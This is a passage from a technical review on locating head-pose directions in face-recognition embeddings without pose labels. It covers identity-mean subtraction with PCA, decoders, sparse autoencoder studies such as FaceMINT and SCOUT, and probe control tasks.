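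Yaw doesn't meet these conditions because it takes both signs, one for left and one for right. When Zhou and Klindt randomly flipped the signs of their hidden variables half the time, the correlation fell to 0.049.

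## How can pose be found in an embedding without pose labels?

One can subtract each person's average embedding from the embeddings of their photographs, then look for the directions along which the remainders vary most. This requires identity labels, or a substitute for them, but pose labels are needed only to check the result. Researchers have used these steps separately, on objects and on faces. No published study appears to have applied them all to a face network trained only on identity and then reported how closely one of the resulting directions follows measured yaw.

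### Subtract the person, then see what varies

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Embed many photographs of many people, with several poses per person.
2. Average each person's embeddings and subtract that average from each of them. What remains is within-identity variation.
3. Pool the remainders from everyone and run principal component analysis (PCA). Its components are directions at right angles to one another, ranked by the variance along them.
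4. For each of the first few components, look at the photographs with the highest and lowest scores. If heads face left at one end and right at the other, the component is a candidate for yaw.
5. Measure yaw with a pose estimator or from known camera positions, and check how closely the scores follow it.

In symbols, let $z_{ik}$ be the embedding of photograph $k$ of person $i$, $m_i$ that person's average and $N$ the number of photographs. The components are the eigenvectors $v$ of the pooled covariance matrix

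$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,k}(z_{ik}-m_i)(z_{ik}-m_i)^{\top},\qquad Sv=\lambda v,$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance along $v$. A photograph's score on a component is $v^{\top}(z_{ik}-m_i)$.

The yaw measurements come last because an investigator who started with them could search all 512 components for the one that best matches yaw, and that search would use pose labels.

Suppose, for example, that embeddings have three numbers, and that Anna's average is $(1,0,0)$ and Ben's is $(0,1,0)$. Each appears in three photographs, and head pose shifts the third number by −0.3, 0 or +0.3. Plain PCA on the six embeddings first finds the direction from Ben to Anna, which has a variance of 0.5. Pose comes second, with a variance of $(0.09+0+0.09)/3=0.06$, or about 11 per cent of the total. Subtracting each person's average leaves the same three remainders for both, $(0,0,-0.3)$, $(0,0,0)$ and $(0,0,0.3)$.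 Only pose still varies, so it becomes the first component.

With only two people, all the identity variance lies along one line, which exaggerates the problem. If there are instead $n$ people whose averages have length one and are at right angles to each other, the identity variance spreads evenly over $n-1$ directions, with $1/n$ in each. With 17 people that is 0.059 per direction, slightly less than the 0.06 for pose. Plain PCA would then rank pose first, even though pose accounts for only 6 per cent of the total variance.

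Real face networks also spread identity across many directions. *Non-Colliding Biometric Identities for Digital Entities* (2026) applied PCA to the average ArcFace embeddings of 360,232 people. The first 93 components covered half the variance, and the first 269 of the 512 covered 95 per cent. An attribute that varies along only a few directions could therefore appear among the top components of plain PCA.

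*Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (Metz, Hill and colleagues, 2025) found that four networks that identify people from images of the whole body did so more accurately when the researchers removed some of the components with the most variance from their embeddings. A linear model could also predict the body's yaw from the embeddings. The removed components evidently contained something that interfered with identification, but the improvement doesn't by itself show that this was yaw.

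Subtracting the averages is still worthwhile because PCA can return mixtures of pose and identity when their variances are similar. The subtraction prevents this whatever the variances are.

Yaw may already be the largest source of variation among photographs of the same person. *Automatic Face Recognition from Video* (2015) describes aligned images of faces moving at random around a frontal position. It reports that the first nonlinear principal component of these images corresponds to yaw, while the alignment largely compensates for pitch. Yaw could therefore come first in the embedding simply because it came first in the images. Running the same five steps on pixels would help check this.

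### Where identity labels enter

The procedure uses identity labels only in step 2, to decide which embeddings to average. Clusters could replace the labels, since a good face network places each person's photographs close together. In *Discovering Intersectional Bias via Directional Alignment in Face Recognition Embeddings*, Serna (2025) chose the number of clusters by standard criteria, and it matched the number of people.

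Clustering mistakes can remove pose information. Colón and colleagues found that an actor's full-profile images formed a separate group from the frontal and 45-degree ones. If a clustering algorithm treated these groups as two people, subtracting each group's average from its images would remove the difference between frontal and profile views.

Even when the identity labels are correct, a person's average embedding can still reflect pose. If someone appears in only two photographs, at yaws of 20 and 40 degrees, the average embedding corresponds to about 30 degrees and the remainders to −10 and +10. Scores should therefore be compared with each photograph's yaw relative to that person's average yaw, rather than with yaw itself. A person with a single photograph contributes nothing, because the remainder is zero.

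Yin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Transfer Learning for Face Recognition with Under-Represented Data*, found that for people with many photographs, the images closest to the average embedding were nearly frontal with neutral expressions. For people with few photographs, the average often leaned towards an irrelevant factor, most commonly pose. To correct for this, the researchers included the embedding of each photograph's mirror image in the average, which should cancel much of the difference between left and right, and left out photographs with extreme estimated yaw. Mirroring needs no pose labels, but excluding photographs by yaw relies on a pose estimator.

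### Can one person's variation be moved to another?

Pooling everyone's remainders makes sense only if turning the head changes different people's embeddings in similar ways. Yin and colleagues tested this by transferring the variation in one person's embeddings to another person's. They wanted to help a face classifier learn people with 20 or fewer training photographs by adding artificial embeddings of those people with more varied poses, expressions and lighting.

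They subtracted the averages, ran PCA on the remainders from people with many photographs, and kept the first 150 of 320 components, which held 95 per cent of the variance. If $Q$ is the matrix with these components as columns, the artificial embedding for person $i$ is

$$\tilde z=m_i+QQ^{\top}(z_{jk}-m_j).$$

It takes person $i$'s average and adds the difference between photograph $k$ of person $j$ and person $j$'s average. In the example above, Anna's right-facing photograph differs from her average by $(0,0,0.3)$. Adding this to Ben's average gives $(0,1,0.3)$, which is Ben's embedding when he faces right.

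Yin and colleagues viewed the result with a decoder, a second network that turns an embedding back into a picture. The decoded faces kept the identity of the person who supplied the average and took on the pose, expression and lighting of the other person's photograph. So at least part of the variation is shared between people. But the experiment moved 150 components together, so it doesn't show that any single one corresponds to yaw.

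It is also limited evidence about identity training, because the researchers trained the layer they analysed both to identify people and to let the decoder reconstruct the photograph. They added reconstruction so that this layer would keep pose, expression and lighting, and a later part of the network then filtered the layer's output for identification. A network trained on identity alone has no reconstruction objective to make it keep that information.

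### How much of the change is shared?

In *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, Aubry and Russell (2015) measured how much of the change in a network's features with viewpoint is the same for different objects. They rendered 3D models of cars, chairs, sofas, toilets and beds, so they knew the viewpoint exactly. They passed the images through three networks: AlexNet and a VGG network, both trained to recognise objects, and Places, which has AlexNet's design but was trained to recognise scenes.

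Every model appeared in every view, so they could separate the factors by averaging. The average over all models at a given viewpoint shows the effect of viewpoint, and the average over all viewpoints of a given model shows the effect of that model. After centring the features, they wrote

$$F(\text{view},\text{model})=F_{\text{view}}+F_{\text{model}}+\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is an interaction, the part of the response that depends on the particular combination of view and model. The three terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total. The researchers ran separate experiments on rotation, on shifts within the picture and on changes of size, and averaged the results under the name "viewpoint". These are AlexNet's shares of variance in per cent, from its last pooling layer to its last hidden layer:

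| Layer | Viewpoint | Individual model | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pool5 | 26.4 | 28.2 | 45.0 |
| fc6 | 19.4 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| fc7 | 15.6 | 49.4 | 35.0 |

The share for viewpoint was 17.8 per cent in the last hidden layer of Places and 12.3 per cent in that of VGG. It fell with depth in all three networks, while the share for the individual model rose. AlexNet showed the same trend more weakly on real photographs of 80 objects on a turntable, where the share for rotation fell from 35.4 to 29.5 per cent.

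Aubry and Russell take the shrinking interaction as a sign that viewpoint and model become easier to separate in later layers. But the procedure described here subtracts each model's average, which removes only $F_{\text{model}}$ and leaves both viewpoint and interaction. In AlexNet, viewpoint makes up 37 per cent of the remaining variation at pool5 and $15.6/(15.6+35.0)$, or about 31 per cent, in the last hidden layer. By this measure, separation does not improve with depth, and most of the variation within a single object is specific to that object.

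PCA can still find the shared part, because it lies mostly in a few directions. In AlexNet's last hidden layer, about six components covered 95 per cent of the viewpoint variance, while the interaction typically needed more than a thousand. The leading components after subtraction should therefore mostly reflect viewpoint.

Face networks may divide the variance differently because they are trained to distinguish individuals, whereas AlexNet and VGG were trained to classify objects by category, which doesn't require telling one chair from another. Still, the interaction probably has a counterpart in faces, since Parde and colleagues found that the features distinguishing frontal from profile views vary from person to person.

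Without the separation, the first two components of AlexNet's pool5 features mixed viewpoint with object style and were hard to interpret. With it, the views formed a clear pattern. At fc6, the pattern was largely the same for left- and right-facing objects, so a component there would mostly reflect how far an object had turned rather than in which direction.

### Making a direction visible

Looking at the photographs at both ends of a component is a crude way to identify it, because they differ in much more than one attribute. A decoder allows a cleaner comparison. One starts with the embedding $z$ of a single photograph, moves it along the direction $v$, and decodes each step:

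$$\hat{x}(\alpha)=D(z+\alpha v).$$

Here $D$ is the decoder and $\alpha$ is the step size. If the face turns while its features stay the same, $v$ looks like a yaw direction. But the decoder can introduce changes that don't come from $v$, so a turning head in the decoded images doesn't prove that $v$ encodes yaw.

In *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Plesh, Križaj and colleagues (2024) used decoders on three face networks. They searched for some directions with attribute labels and for others without. Two of the networks, a VGG16 and a ResNet, were trained with softmax losses, and the VGG16 was then fine-tuned with a triplet loss like FaceNet's. The third was a ResNet trained with ArcFace.

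Their label-free method varies one part of the face at a time. They took 163 frontal photographs and blended the nose, eye region or lower face from one photograph into another, which supplied the rest of the face. They averaged the embeddings of all the blends that shared the same surrounding face and subtracted that average from each of them, then ran PCA on the pooled differences. This is the same procedure as before, except that the embeddings are grouped by surrounding face instead of by person.

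They named the components by looking at decoded faces. The first three components for the nose appeared to be its length, the prominence of its bridge and its width. Those for the eye region appeared to be shadowed or sunken eyes, eyebrow thickness and iris colour, and those for the lower face appeared to be facial hair, cheekbones and the distance from nose to mouth. The components were broadly the same in all three networks, although the nose components were least cleanly separated from other features in the ArcFace network.

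This search could not have found pose, because every photograph was frontal. PCA captures only the variation in its input images, so finding yaw requires photographs of turned heads.

For pose, illumination and expression, Plesh and colleagues used labels from Multi-PIE, a collection of studio photos with controlled cameras and lighting. They averaged the embeddings at each of five yaws (−30, −15, 0, 15 and 30 degrees) and subtracted the frontal average from the other four. Adding one of these differences to a new person's embedding turned the decoded face, with few side effects in the two softmax networks. The turn was weaker with ArcFace. They suggest ArcFace may be more robust to pose, but each network had its own decoder, which could also explain the difference.

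The results for illumination and expression were as follows:

- The VGG16 network encoded both the strength and direction of the light, while the decoded faces from the two ResNets mainly showed its average strength.
- Decoded expressions were most faithful for VGG16 and least faithful for ArcFace. Moving up to twice the average difference from a neutral face made an expression stronger still.

These results show that face embeddings contain pose directions that carry over to new people, but not that a search without pose labels would find those directions.

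### A curve instead of a line

Plesh and colleagues also drew a two-dimensional map that preserved the distances between the five average pose embeddings as closely as possible. In all three networks, the averages formed a horseshoe. When they instead fitted a single direction by linear regression, moving embeddings along it turned the decoded head properly only in the softmax ResNet. They think the curved path is probably why this failed in the other two networks. Another possible reason is that regression weights need not point in the direction embeddings move as pose changes.

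A curved path also affects what PCA finds. Suppose in the earlier example that turning the head either way also raises a fourth number by 0.2. After subtracting the averages, the first component is still the third number, which gives signed yaw. The fourth number forms a second component, with about 13 per cent of the remaining variance. This component is uncorrelated with signed yaw, because it is the same for left and right turns, but it follows absolute yaw perfectly. A researcher who compared the components only with signed yaw would miss it.

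Comparing each component with both signed and absolute yaw avoids this. Using both is especially important for networks trained on mirrored photographs, which may preserve how far a head has turned better than the direction it turned.

### Directions inside image generators

Researchers often search for pose directions without labels in image generators rather than in face classifiers. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, froze a generator, a network that turns random vectors into pictures, and trained a set of candidate directions together with a second network. The second network received a picture before and after a shift along one of the directions and predicted the direction and size of the shift. This training favoured directions whose effects were easy to tell apart. In a generator trained on ImageNet, human assessors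 classed 45 per cent of the interpretable directions as geometric, a category that includes zooming, shifting and rotation. A direction that turns the head in a generated portrait would show that the generator had learned to produce turned heads, but it would not be evidence that a face classifier encodes pose, because the method never uses one. The decoders that Plesh and colleagues used also produce pictures, but they take the classifier's embedding as input, and the directions come from that embedding.

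### Grouping faces by a shared direction

Serna's method, LatentAlign, looks for attributes that different people share, and it does not subtract averages. Its main purpose is to find groups of people whom face-recognition systems often confuse.

Ordinary clustering is poorly suited to finding features such as pose because it groups embeddings by distance, and in a face network the tightest clusters are images of the same person. Two different people wearing turbans may have embeddings that are far apart overall but have a component in the same direction.

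The method starts with a small group of similar embeddings and computes its average direction,

$$v\propto\sum_{j\in G}\frac{z_j}{c_j},$$

where $G$ is the group, $c_j$ is the number of photographs in the group of the person shown in photograph $j$, and $v$ has length one. The division gives each person equal weight, so nobody with many photographs can pull the direction towards their own face. This is where identity labels enter. The algorithm then adds the photograph whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to $v$, recomputes $v$, and repeats until no remaining photograph exceeds a chosen threshold.

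Averaging works because individual differences tend to cancel. Suppose each embedding has length one and is the sum of a shared part of length 0.3 and an individual part of length 0.95, with the individual parts at right angles to each other and to the shared part. A single embedding has a cosine of 0.3 with the shared direction. The average of 10 people's embeddings has a cosine of about 0.7, and the average of 100 people's has a cosine of about 0.95.

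Serna applied the method to four face networks, including ArcFace and CosFace, and two photograph collections. The groups it found included white blonde women, young Indian women, older Indian men in turbans, Chinese men with moustaches in black-and-white photographs, men in baseball helmets, and bald men with light or dark skin. Serna also moved other people's embeddings along a group's direction and decoded them. The decoded faces gained many of the group's attributes, with some inconsistencies between the two decoders.

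To check the groups, Serna measured the average number of CelebA's 40 attributes that differed between two members of a group. With ArcFace embeddings and groups of about 100 photographs, the average was 6.38 for LatentAlign and 7.73 for k-means, a standard clustering method. The advantage was smaller for groups of about 50, and with one network k-means did slightly better.

No group dominated by pose or blur appeared, but this is weak evidence against a pose direction because the threshold may have excluded such a group. In Serna's CelebA examples, a photograph could join a group only if its cosine with the group's direction was at least 0.35. If the group's members had only pose in common, pose would have to account for at least $0.35^2$, or about 12 per cent, of each embedding's squared length. In the calculation above, the shared part has a length of 0.3, which is below the threshold,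 so the group would stop growing even though the direction exists.

The choice of starting group also matters. When Serna started with a single photograph, the method mostly found lookalikes, but when he started with four Asian women in tennis caps, it found more people in tennis caps. Starting with four people in left profile might likewise produce a group of profiles, but someone would first have to choose them by pose.

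Subtracting each person's average embedding works better for finding pose because it removes lasting traits such as sex and ancestry, which could otherwise define a group instead of pose. What remains may still mix yaw with expression, lighting and image quality. PCA separates these factors only if they vary independently and have clearly different variances.

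## What do sparse autoencoders find in face embeddings?

The features that sparse autoencoders find in face embeddings include ones for beards, baldness, glasses, hats and infants. Neither of the two main published studies reports a pose feature, but both could easily have missed one. The researchers in one study mostly inspected rare features, and a yaw feature would probably be common. Those in the other searched only for attributes they had first described in words.

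### Why one unit mixes several attributes

A face network may have far more attributes to encode than the 512 numbers in its embedding. According to the superposition hypothesis, it can still encode them all if each photograph shows only a few, by giving each attribute its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Each unit would then contribute to many directions and so respond to several unrelated attributes.

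Suppose an embedding uses two numbers to encode three attributes: a beard as $(1, 0)$, a hat as $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and glasses as $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The first number rises with a beard and falls with a hat or glasses, so its value has no single meaning. PCA can't separate the three attributes either, because it returns at most two directions for a two-dimensional embedding.

Taking the dot product of the embedding with each of the three directions, and setting negative results to zero, separates the attributes. For someone wearing only a hat, the products are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, which become 0, 1 and 0. For someone with a hat and glasses, the embedding is $(-1, 0)$ and the results are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives the right attributes at half strength. The method works only if few attributes occur together, because someone with all three has the embedding $(0, 0)$, the same as someone with none.

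### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from the embeddings alone. In the form that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use, an encoder turns the embedding $z$ into a long list of feature activations $a$, and a weighted sum of learned vectors turns these back into an approximate embedding $\hat z$:

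$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(z-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat z=b+\sum_n a_n d_n.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, $W$ is the encoder's weight matrix, and $b$ and $c$ are offsets. The vectors $d_n$ form the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the embedding has numbers. Training minimises

$$\lVert z-\hat z\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_n a_n.$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second penalises activation, so the autoencoder learns to represent each embedding with few features, and a larger $\lambda$ makes it use fewer. Instead of using a penalty, some versions keep the $k$ largest activations and set the rest to zero.

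This training needs no labels, not even for identity, so the dictionary has to represent identity as well as everything else. Some of its features respond to only one person.

### Sixteen named features, none of them pose

In *FaceMINT*, Rot, Jutreša and colleagues (2025) trained four types of sparse autoencoder on embeddings from two face networks, a convolutional AdaFace network and a transformer called SwinFace. SwinFace also learned to predict expression, age and other attributes, so its results are weaker evidence about training on identity alone. The photographs came from Glint360K, a public collection of about 17 million images.

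Each dictionary had 65,536 features. The autoencoders reconstructed the embeddings almost perfectly, but they used between 200 and 941 active features per image, which makes this easier. Any embedding of 512 numbers is an exact weighted sum of 512 independent directions, so 941 active features are more than enough. Seven of the eight AdaFace features that the researchers named came from the autoencoder with 941 active features.

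To name features, the researchers sampled 200 from each dictionary and looked at up to 256 of the images that activated each one most strongly. They rejected features that responded to a single person and accepted a name only if two examiners agreed on it. They report these 16:

- AdaFace: infants, caricatures, overweight people, older men with beards, baseball caps, young Asian men, bindis and bald white men.
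- SwinFace: squinting, eyeglasses, dark hair, Arab headdresses, nasolabial folds (the creases from nose to mouth), large foreheads, obstructed mouths and red cheeks.

The researchers then asked 89 people what the images for 11 of these features had in common. Nearly everyone recognised the infants and caricatures, but only 25 per cent named squinting, 19 per cent red cheeks and 17 per cent large foreheads. Some of the features' names may therefore be wrong.

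They also tested the features by editing photographs to remove an attribute. Removing baseball caps reduced the activation of the cap feature from 1.52 to zero, and removing beards also reduced the beard feature's activation to zero. The total number of active features barely changed, which they take as a sign that the edit switched off only the feature in question. But the cosine between the embeddings before and after removing a cap averaged 0.68, so many other activations must have changed too. The embeddings had a length of about 19, so if dictionary vectors have length one, losing only a feature with an activation of 1.52 would leave the cosine above 0.99.

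None of the 16 names refers to pose. Rot and colleagues also used a pose estimator to compare yaw in the 256 images that activated each feature most with yaw in the 256 that activated it least, and found no statistically significant difference. This comparison tests whether a feature for something else, such as caps, also follows pose, but it doesn't search for pose features.

The averages they report are of signed yaw, which would be close to zero even for a feature that responded to profiles on both sides. The spread is more informative. Yaw had a standard deviation of 28.3 degrees in the images that most activated the cap feature, compared with 20.1 degrees in those that least activated it. For infants, the figures were 14.0 and 20.1. Perhaps photographers often catch baseball players side-on and usually photograph babies from the front. (The comparison for caps is shaky, because one person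 appears in 61 of the 256 images.)

The way the researchers chose features makes the absence of pose among them even less informative. They chose features active on between 0.001 and 0.1 per cent of images, because these were the easiest to interpret. In the least-activating images, which resemble a random sample of the collection, yaw has a standard deviation of about 20 degrees. If yaw follows a bell curve, about 2 per cent of heads are turned more than 40 degrees to a given side. A feature for such turns would be active on about 20 times as many images as the upper limit allows. Only a feature limited to turns of roughly 60 degrees or more would be rare enough. The researchers also looked at some features active on more than 10 per cent of images, and saw no pattern in most of them, but a feature active on 2 per cent would be in neither group.

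### Searching a dictionary with words

In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) replaced manual inspection with a search by text. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of four face networks. Two of the networks were convolutional and two were transformer-based, and each had been trained with the ArcFace, AdaFace or CosFace margin loss. They again used about 17 million embeddings from Glint360K, but with much smaller dictionaries of 8,192 features. They set the activation budget per batch, allowing an average of 32 active features per image.

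The average cosine between an embedding and its reconstruction was between 0.77 and 0.83, depending on the network. The dictionaries fail to reconstruct roughly 31 to 41 per cent of an embedding's squared length. The paper describes the mean squared error of 0.0006 to 0.0008 as low, but the average squared coordinate is only about 0.002, because the embeddings have length one and 512 coordinates.

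Pose could be in the part of the embedding that the dictionary fails to reproduce. A cosine of 0.77 corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees, close to the 38 degrees that Deng and colleagues measured between a photograph's embedding and the same person's average. A dictionary that reproduced each person's average embedding and nothing that varied between their photographs would therefore achieve about the same cosine.

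Learning the dictionary is unsupervised, but naming its features is not. A person first describes a concept in words. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, then scores every training image using three phrases that fit the concept and three that don't. For baldness, the phrases include "hairless head" and "thick hair". The 1,024 images with the highest scores and the 1,024 with the lowest form two groups. For each feature $n$ and concept $c$, the selectivity score is

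$$S_n(c)=r_n^{+}(c)-r_n^{-}(c),$$

where $r_n^{+}$ is the share of the high-scoring group in which the feature is active and $r_n^{-}$ the share of the low-scoring group. A feature that is active on 90 per cent of bald people and 5 per cent of people with thick hair has a selectivity of 0.85.

The ten most selective features go on to a second test. The method takes the 10,000 images that activate a feature most strongly, excluding repeats of the same person, and computes the share that CLIP assigns to the concept:

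$$A_n(c)=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{I\in T_n}\mathbf{1}\big[s_c(I)>\tfrac12\big].$$

Here $T_n$ is the set of images and $s_c(I)$ is CLIP's score for image $I$. The method keeps a feature if this agreement score is at least 80 per cent. Both tests use the same CLIP scores, so any mistake CLIP makes about a concept would affect both.

This search can find pose only if someone looks for it. The text of *SCOUT* reports no pose results and mentions pose only when describing earlier work. Anyone with the trained dictionaries could try phrases such as "face in left profile" or replace CLIP with a pose estimator.

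### Editing an embedding

To test a feature, Todorov and colleagues add its dictionary vector, scaled to length one, to an embedding and restore the original length:

$$z'(\alpha)=\frac{z+\alpha\,d_n}{\lVert z+\alpha\,d_n\rVert}.$$

The edit is applied to the original embedding instead of its reconstruction, so it keeps whatever the dictionary does not capture. A decoder then produces a face from the edited embedding, and CLIP scores this face using phrases that were not used to choose the feature. The gain is this score minus the score of the face decoded from the unedited embedding.

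For baldness, the average gain at $\alpha=0.4$ was between 0.28 and 0.53 across the four networks. The researchers also compared their method with StyleCLIP and W+ Adapter, which edit a face image and then compute a new embedding. Each cell gives the largest gain a method reached, followed by the cosine between the original and edited embeddings at that gain:

| Attribute | SCOUT | StyleCLIP | W+ Adapter |
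| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bald | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.96, 0.49 | 0.88, 0.55 |
| Smiling | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.92, 0.63 | 0.96, 0.47 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.93, 0.71 | 0.96, 0.66 |
| East Asian | 0.53, 0.76 | 0.71, 0.12 | 0.69, 0.46 |

These gains are not typical, because the researchers counted a gain as reached if at least 10 per cent of the image and network combinations attained it. The cosines also measure different things. SCOUT's compares the embedding before and after a small shift, while those for the other two include every change caused by editing and re-encoding the image. A fairer comparison would pass SCOUT's decoded faces back through the face network.

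For the ArcFace network, the researchers also decoded edits for four concepts with a second, independently trained decoder, Arc2Face. Each attribute increased with both decoders, though by different amounts, which makes it less likely that the changes came from the decoder alone.

### Is identity really preserved?

The researchers also made a strong edit ($\alpha=1$) along every direction in each dictionary. They edited one embedding in each LFW pair and checked whether photographs of the same person still matched. Without edits, the networks missed between 0.20 and 0.33 per cent of matches. Todorov and colleagues conclude that the edits left verification essentially unchanged, although the worst one roughly tripled one network's rate of missed matches, from 0.23 to 0.73 per cent.

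The test used a lenient threshold, at which 1 per cent of pairs of strangers count as a match. A rough calculation shows why this matters. If $d_n$ is at right angles to both embeddings in a pair, an edit with $\alpha=1$ divides their cosine by $\sqrt2$. An easy pair with a cosine of 0.6 falls to 0.42, and a hard one with a cosine of 0.28, like the opposite profiles in the earlier ArcFace example, falls to 0.20. If strangers' embeddings were random directions in 512 dimensions, a false-match rate of 1 per cent would put the threshold at about 0.10, and the hard pair would still match. At one in a million, the threshold would be about 0.21, and the edit would turn the match into a miss. (Real thresholds are probably higher, because strangers' embeddings are not spread so evenly.)

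The same calculation applies to any direction at right angles to the pair, including a random one. The result is therefore better evidence of how much disturbance the threshold tolerates than of whether the features are separate from identity. The paper reports no comparison with random directions and no false-match rate after editing.

### One yaw feature or several?

A dictionary that encodes yaw may split it across several features. Activations can't be negative, so a feature that grows as the head turns left must stay at zero when the head turns right. Encoding yaw in both directions therefore takes at least two features, even if yaw follows a straight line through the embedding space.

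If yaw follows a curve, the penalty on activation can favour many more features. Suppose the embeddings lie on a circle of radius one and the dictionary has four features spaced 90 degrees apart. A point halfway between two of them needs an activation of 0.71 from each, for a total of 1.41. With eight evenly spaced features, the total at a halfway point falls to 1.08, and with 24 it falls to 1.01. Adding features reduces the penalty because each point is then closer to the direction of some feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* that autoencoders trained on a circle do cover it with many features, each active on a short arc.

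When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, however, extra features stopped helping the autoencoders at about two per dimension, probably one for each end of each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic. It may also fit yaw better, since a slight turn presumably shifts the embedding less than a full profile does. The horseshoe that Plesh and colleagues found in average pose embeddings has two dimensions, so I would expect about four features, for faces turned left, turned right, turned either way and frontal.

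Real language models give messier results. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied continuous concepts such as temperature, colour and calendar years in Llama 3.1 8B. They distinguish between a small group of features that are active together across a concept's whole range, separate features that each cover part of it, and many redundant features that overlap. The five types of autoencoder they tested mostly produced overlapping features. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to a particular decade and others to the year's last digit.

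If face networks behave the same way, inspecting one feature at a time might show faces turned 20 to 40 degrees to the left, or nothing recognisable. Editing a single feature could also fail to turn the head properly, because it would push the embedding off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues suggest grouping features by how often they are active together, after correcting for how common each one is. In a small test on three concepts, this worked better than grouping features whose dictionary vectors point in similar directions.

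SCOUT's search would also miss features for intermediate angles. Its high-scoring group contains only 1,024 of about 17 million images, so a search for profiles would probably select the most extreme ones. A feature active only between 20 and 40 degrees would be inactive on nearly all of them, so its selectivity would be close to zero.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that representations consist of discrete features. In their theory, a larger dictionary keeps the common features that a smaller one found and adds rarer ones. They tested this on two text-embedding models. About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had counterparts in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. If the theory holds for faces, "turned left" and "turned right" should persist as the dictionary grows. If autoencoders instead divide a curve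 into ranges, larger dictionaries should contain more yaw features, each covering a narrower range. One could test this by training dictionaries of several sizes on one face network and plotting every feature's activation against yaw.

A sparse autoencoder that allows only a few active features per embedding may not represent yaw at all. In the network that Parde, Hill and colleagues studied, viewpoint explained about 0.2 per cent of the variance in a typical unit. If that holds for the whole embedding, a typical turn of the head shifts an embedding of length one by about $\sqrt{0.002}\approx0.045$. In SCOUT, 32 active features account for about 60 per cent of the squared length, so their typical activation is about $\sqrt{0.6/32}\approx0.14$. A yaw feature would therefore rarely be among the strongest 32 for a typical turn, though it might be for a turn three times as large.

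Subtracting each person's average embedding before training the autoencoder would remove most of this competition, because the autoencoder would then use its entire budget for within-identity variation.

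## How can one tell that a discovered feature is pose and that the classifier uses it?

An investigator can test whether a feature is pose by changing only the pose of a face and checking whether the feature changes too. Testing whether the classifier uses the feature means changing only the feature and checking whether the decision changes. Both tests are needed because a feature can pass either one and fail the other.

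### What travels with pose

In ordinary photographs, pose varies along with other properties of the image. A ceiling camera may catch faces that are both turned and blurred. In a studio, each yaw may have its own camera, with its own lens and colour balance. A feature that responds to any of these properties will correlate with yaw. If blur has a correlation of 0.6 with how far the head is turned, a feature that measures only blur will have the same correlation, and it will reappear in more photographs of the same kind.

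Rendered faces avoid this problem. With a 3D model, an investigator can turn a head while the skin, lighting, background and camera stay the same, much as Aubry and Russell did with chairs and cars. A yaw feature should change steadily as the head turns, but hardly change when the investigator blurs a frontal view. If the feature doesn't respond to the turn, this may be because rendered faces look too unlike photographs. Checking whether the network recognises the rendered people at all would help test that explanation.

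Mirroring real photographs is an easier test. It reverses yaw but keeps the person, camera and blur the same, so a feature for left-turned heads should switch off when a photograph of one is mirrored. However, mirroring also reverses the direction of the light, so the feature could be responding to that instead. The test also can't show whether a feature responds to blur or to how far the head is turned in either direction, because mirroring changes neither.

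### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

A probe can also predict an attribute by memorising examples. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes of ELMo, a language model, a second task with meaningless labels. The real task was to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags. In the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could get these tags right only by memorising which tag went with each word.

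They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. These are their results in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and could memorise nearly all the random tags. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer. In a face network, identity tends to become easier to read in later layers, so a yaw probe that relied on recognising people would be more accurate there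 even if those layers did not encode yaw any better.

For faces, the control task would give each person one random yaw for all their photographs. Even a linear probe might do well on this task. In the first experiment by Parde and colleagues, network B had embeddings of 512 numbers, and the photographs showed 500 people. A linear probe would have 513 adjustable numbers, so it could fit any choice of yaws to the people's average embeddings. In the group's 2020 experiment, with 3,531 people, it could fit only about 15 per cent of the variation in such random labels.

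Testing the probe on new people removes the problem, because it cannot learn their randomly assigned yaws from the fitting data. The control task is still useful for checking the split between fitting and test data. If the probe predicts the random labels better than chance, some people are probably in both sets, perhaps under two names.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task used to measure selectivity is unnatural, since the best model for it is a pure memoriser. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which would have made it the least selective of those compared, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. I would treat low selectivity as a warning because, as Barez and colleagues put it, it leaves open whether the probe relied on spurious features.

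Random labels are a less informative control for a direction found without fitting a probe, so the natural comparison is with random directions. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), which studies directions in language models, uses both controls and compares each result with the mean and spread of the control scores. To test a candidate yaw direction, one could compute the correlation with yaw for a thousand random directions and count how many standard deviations the candidate's correlation lies above their mean.

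### Choosing the best of thousands

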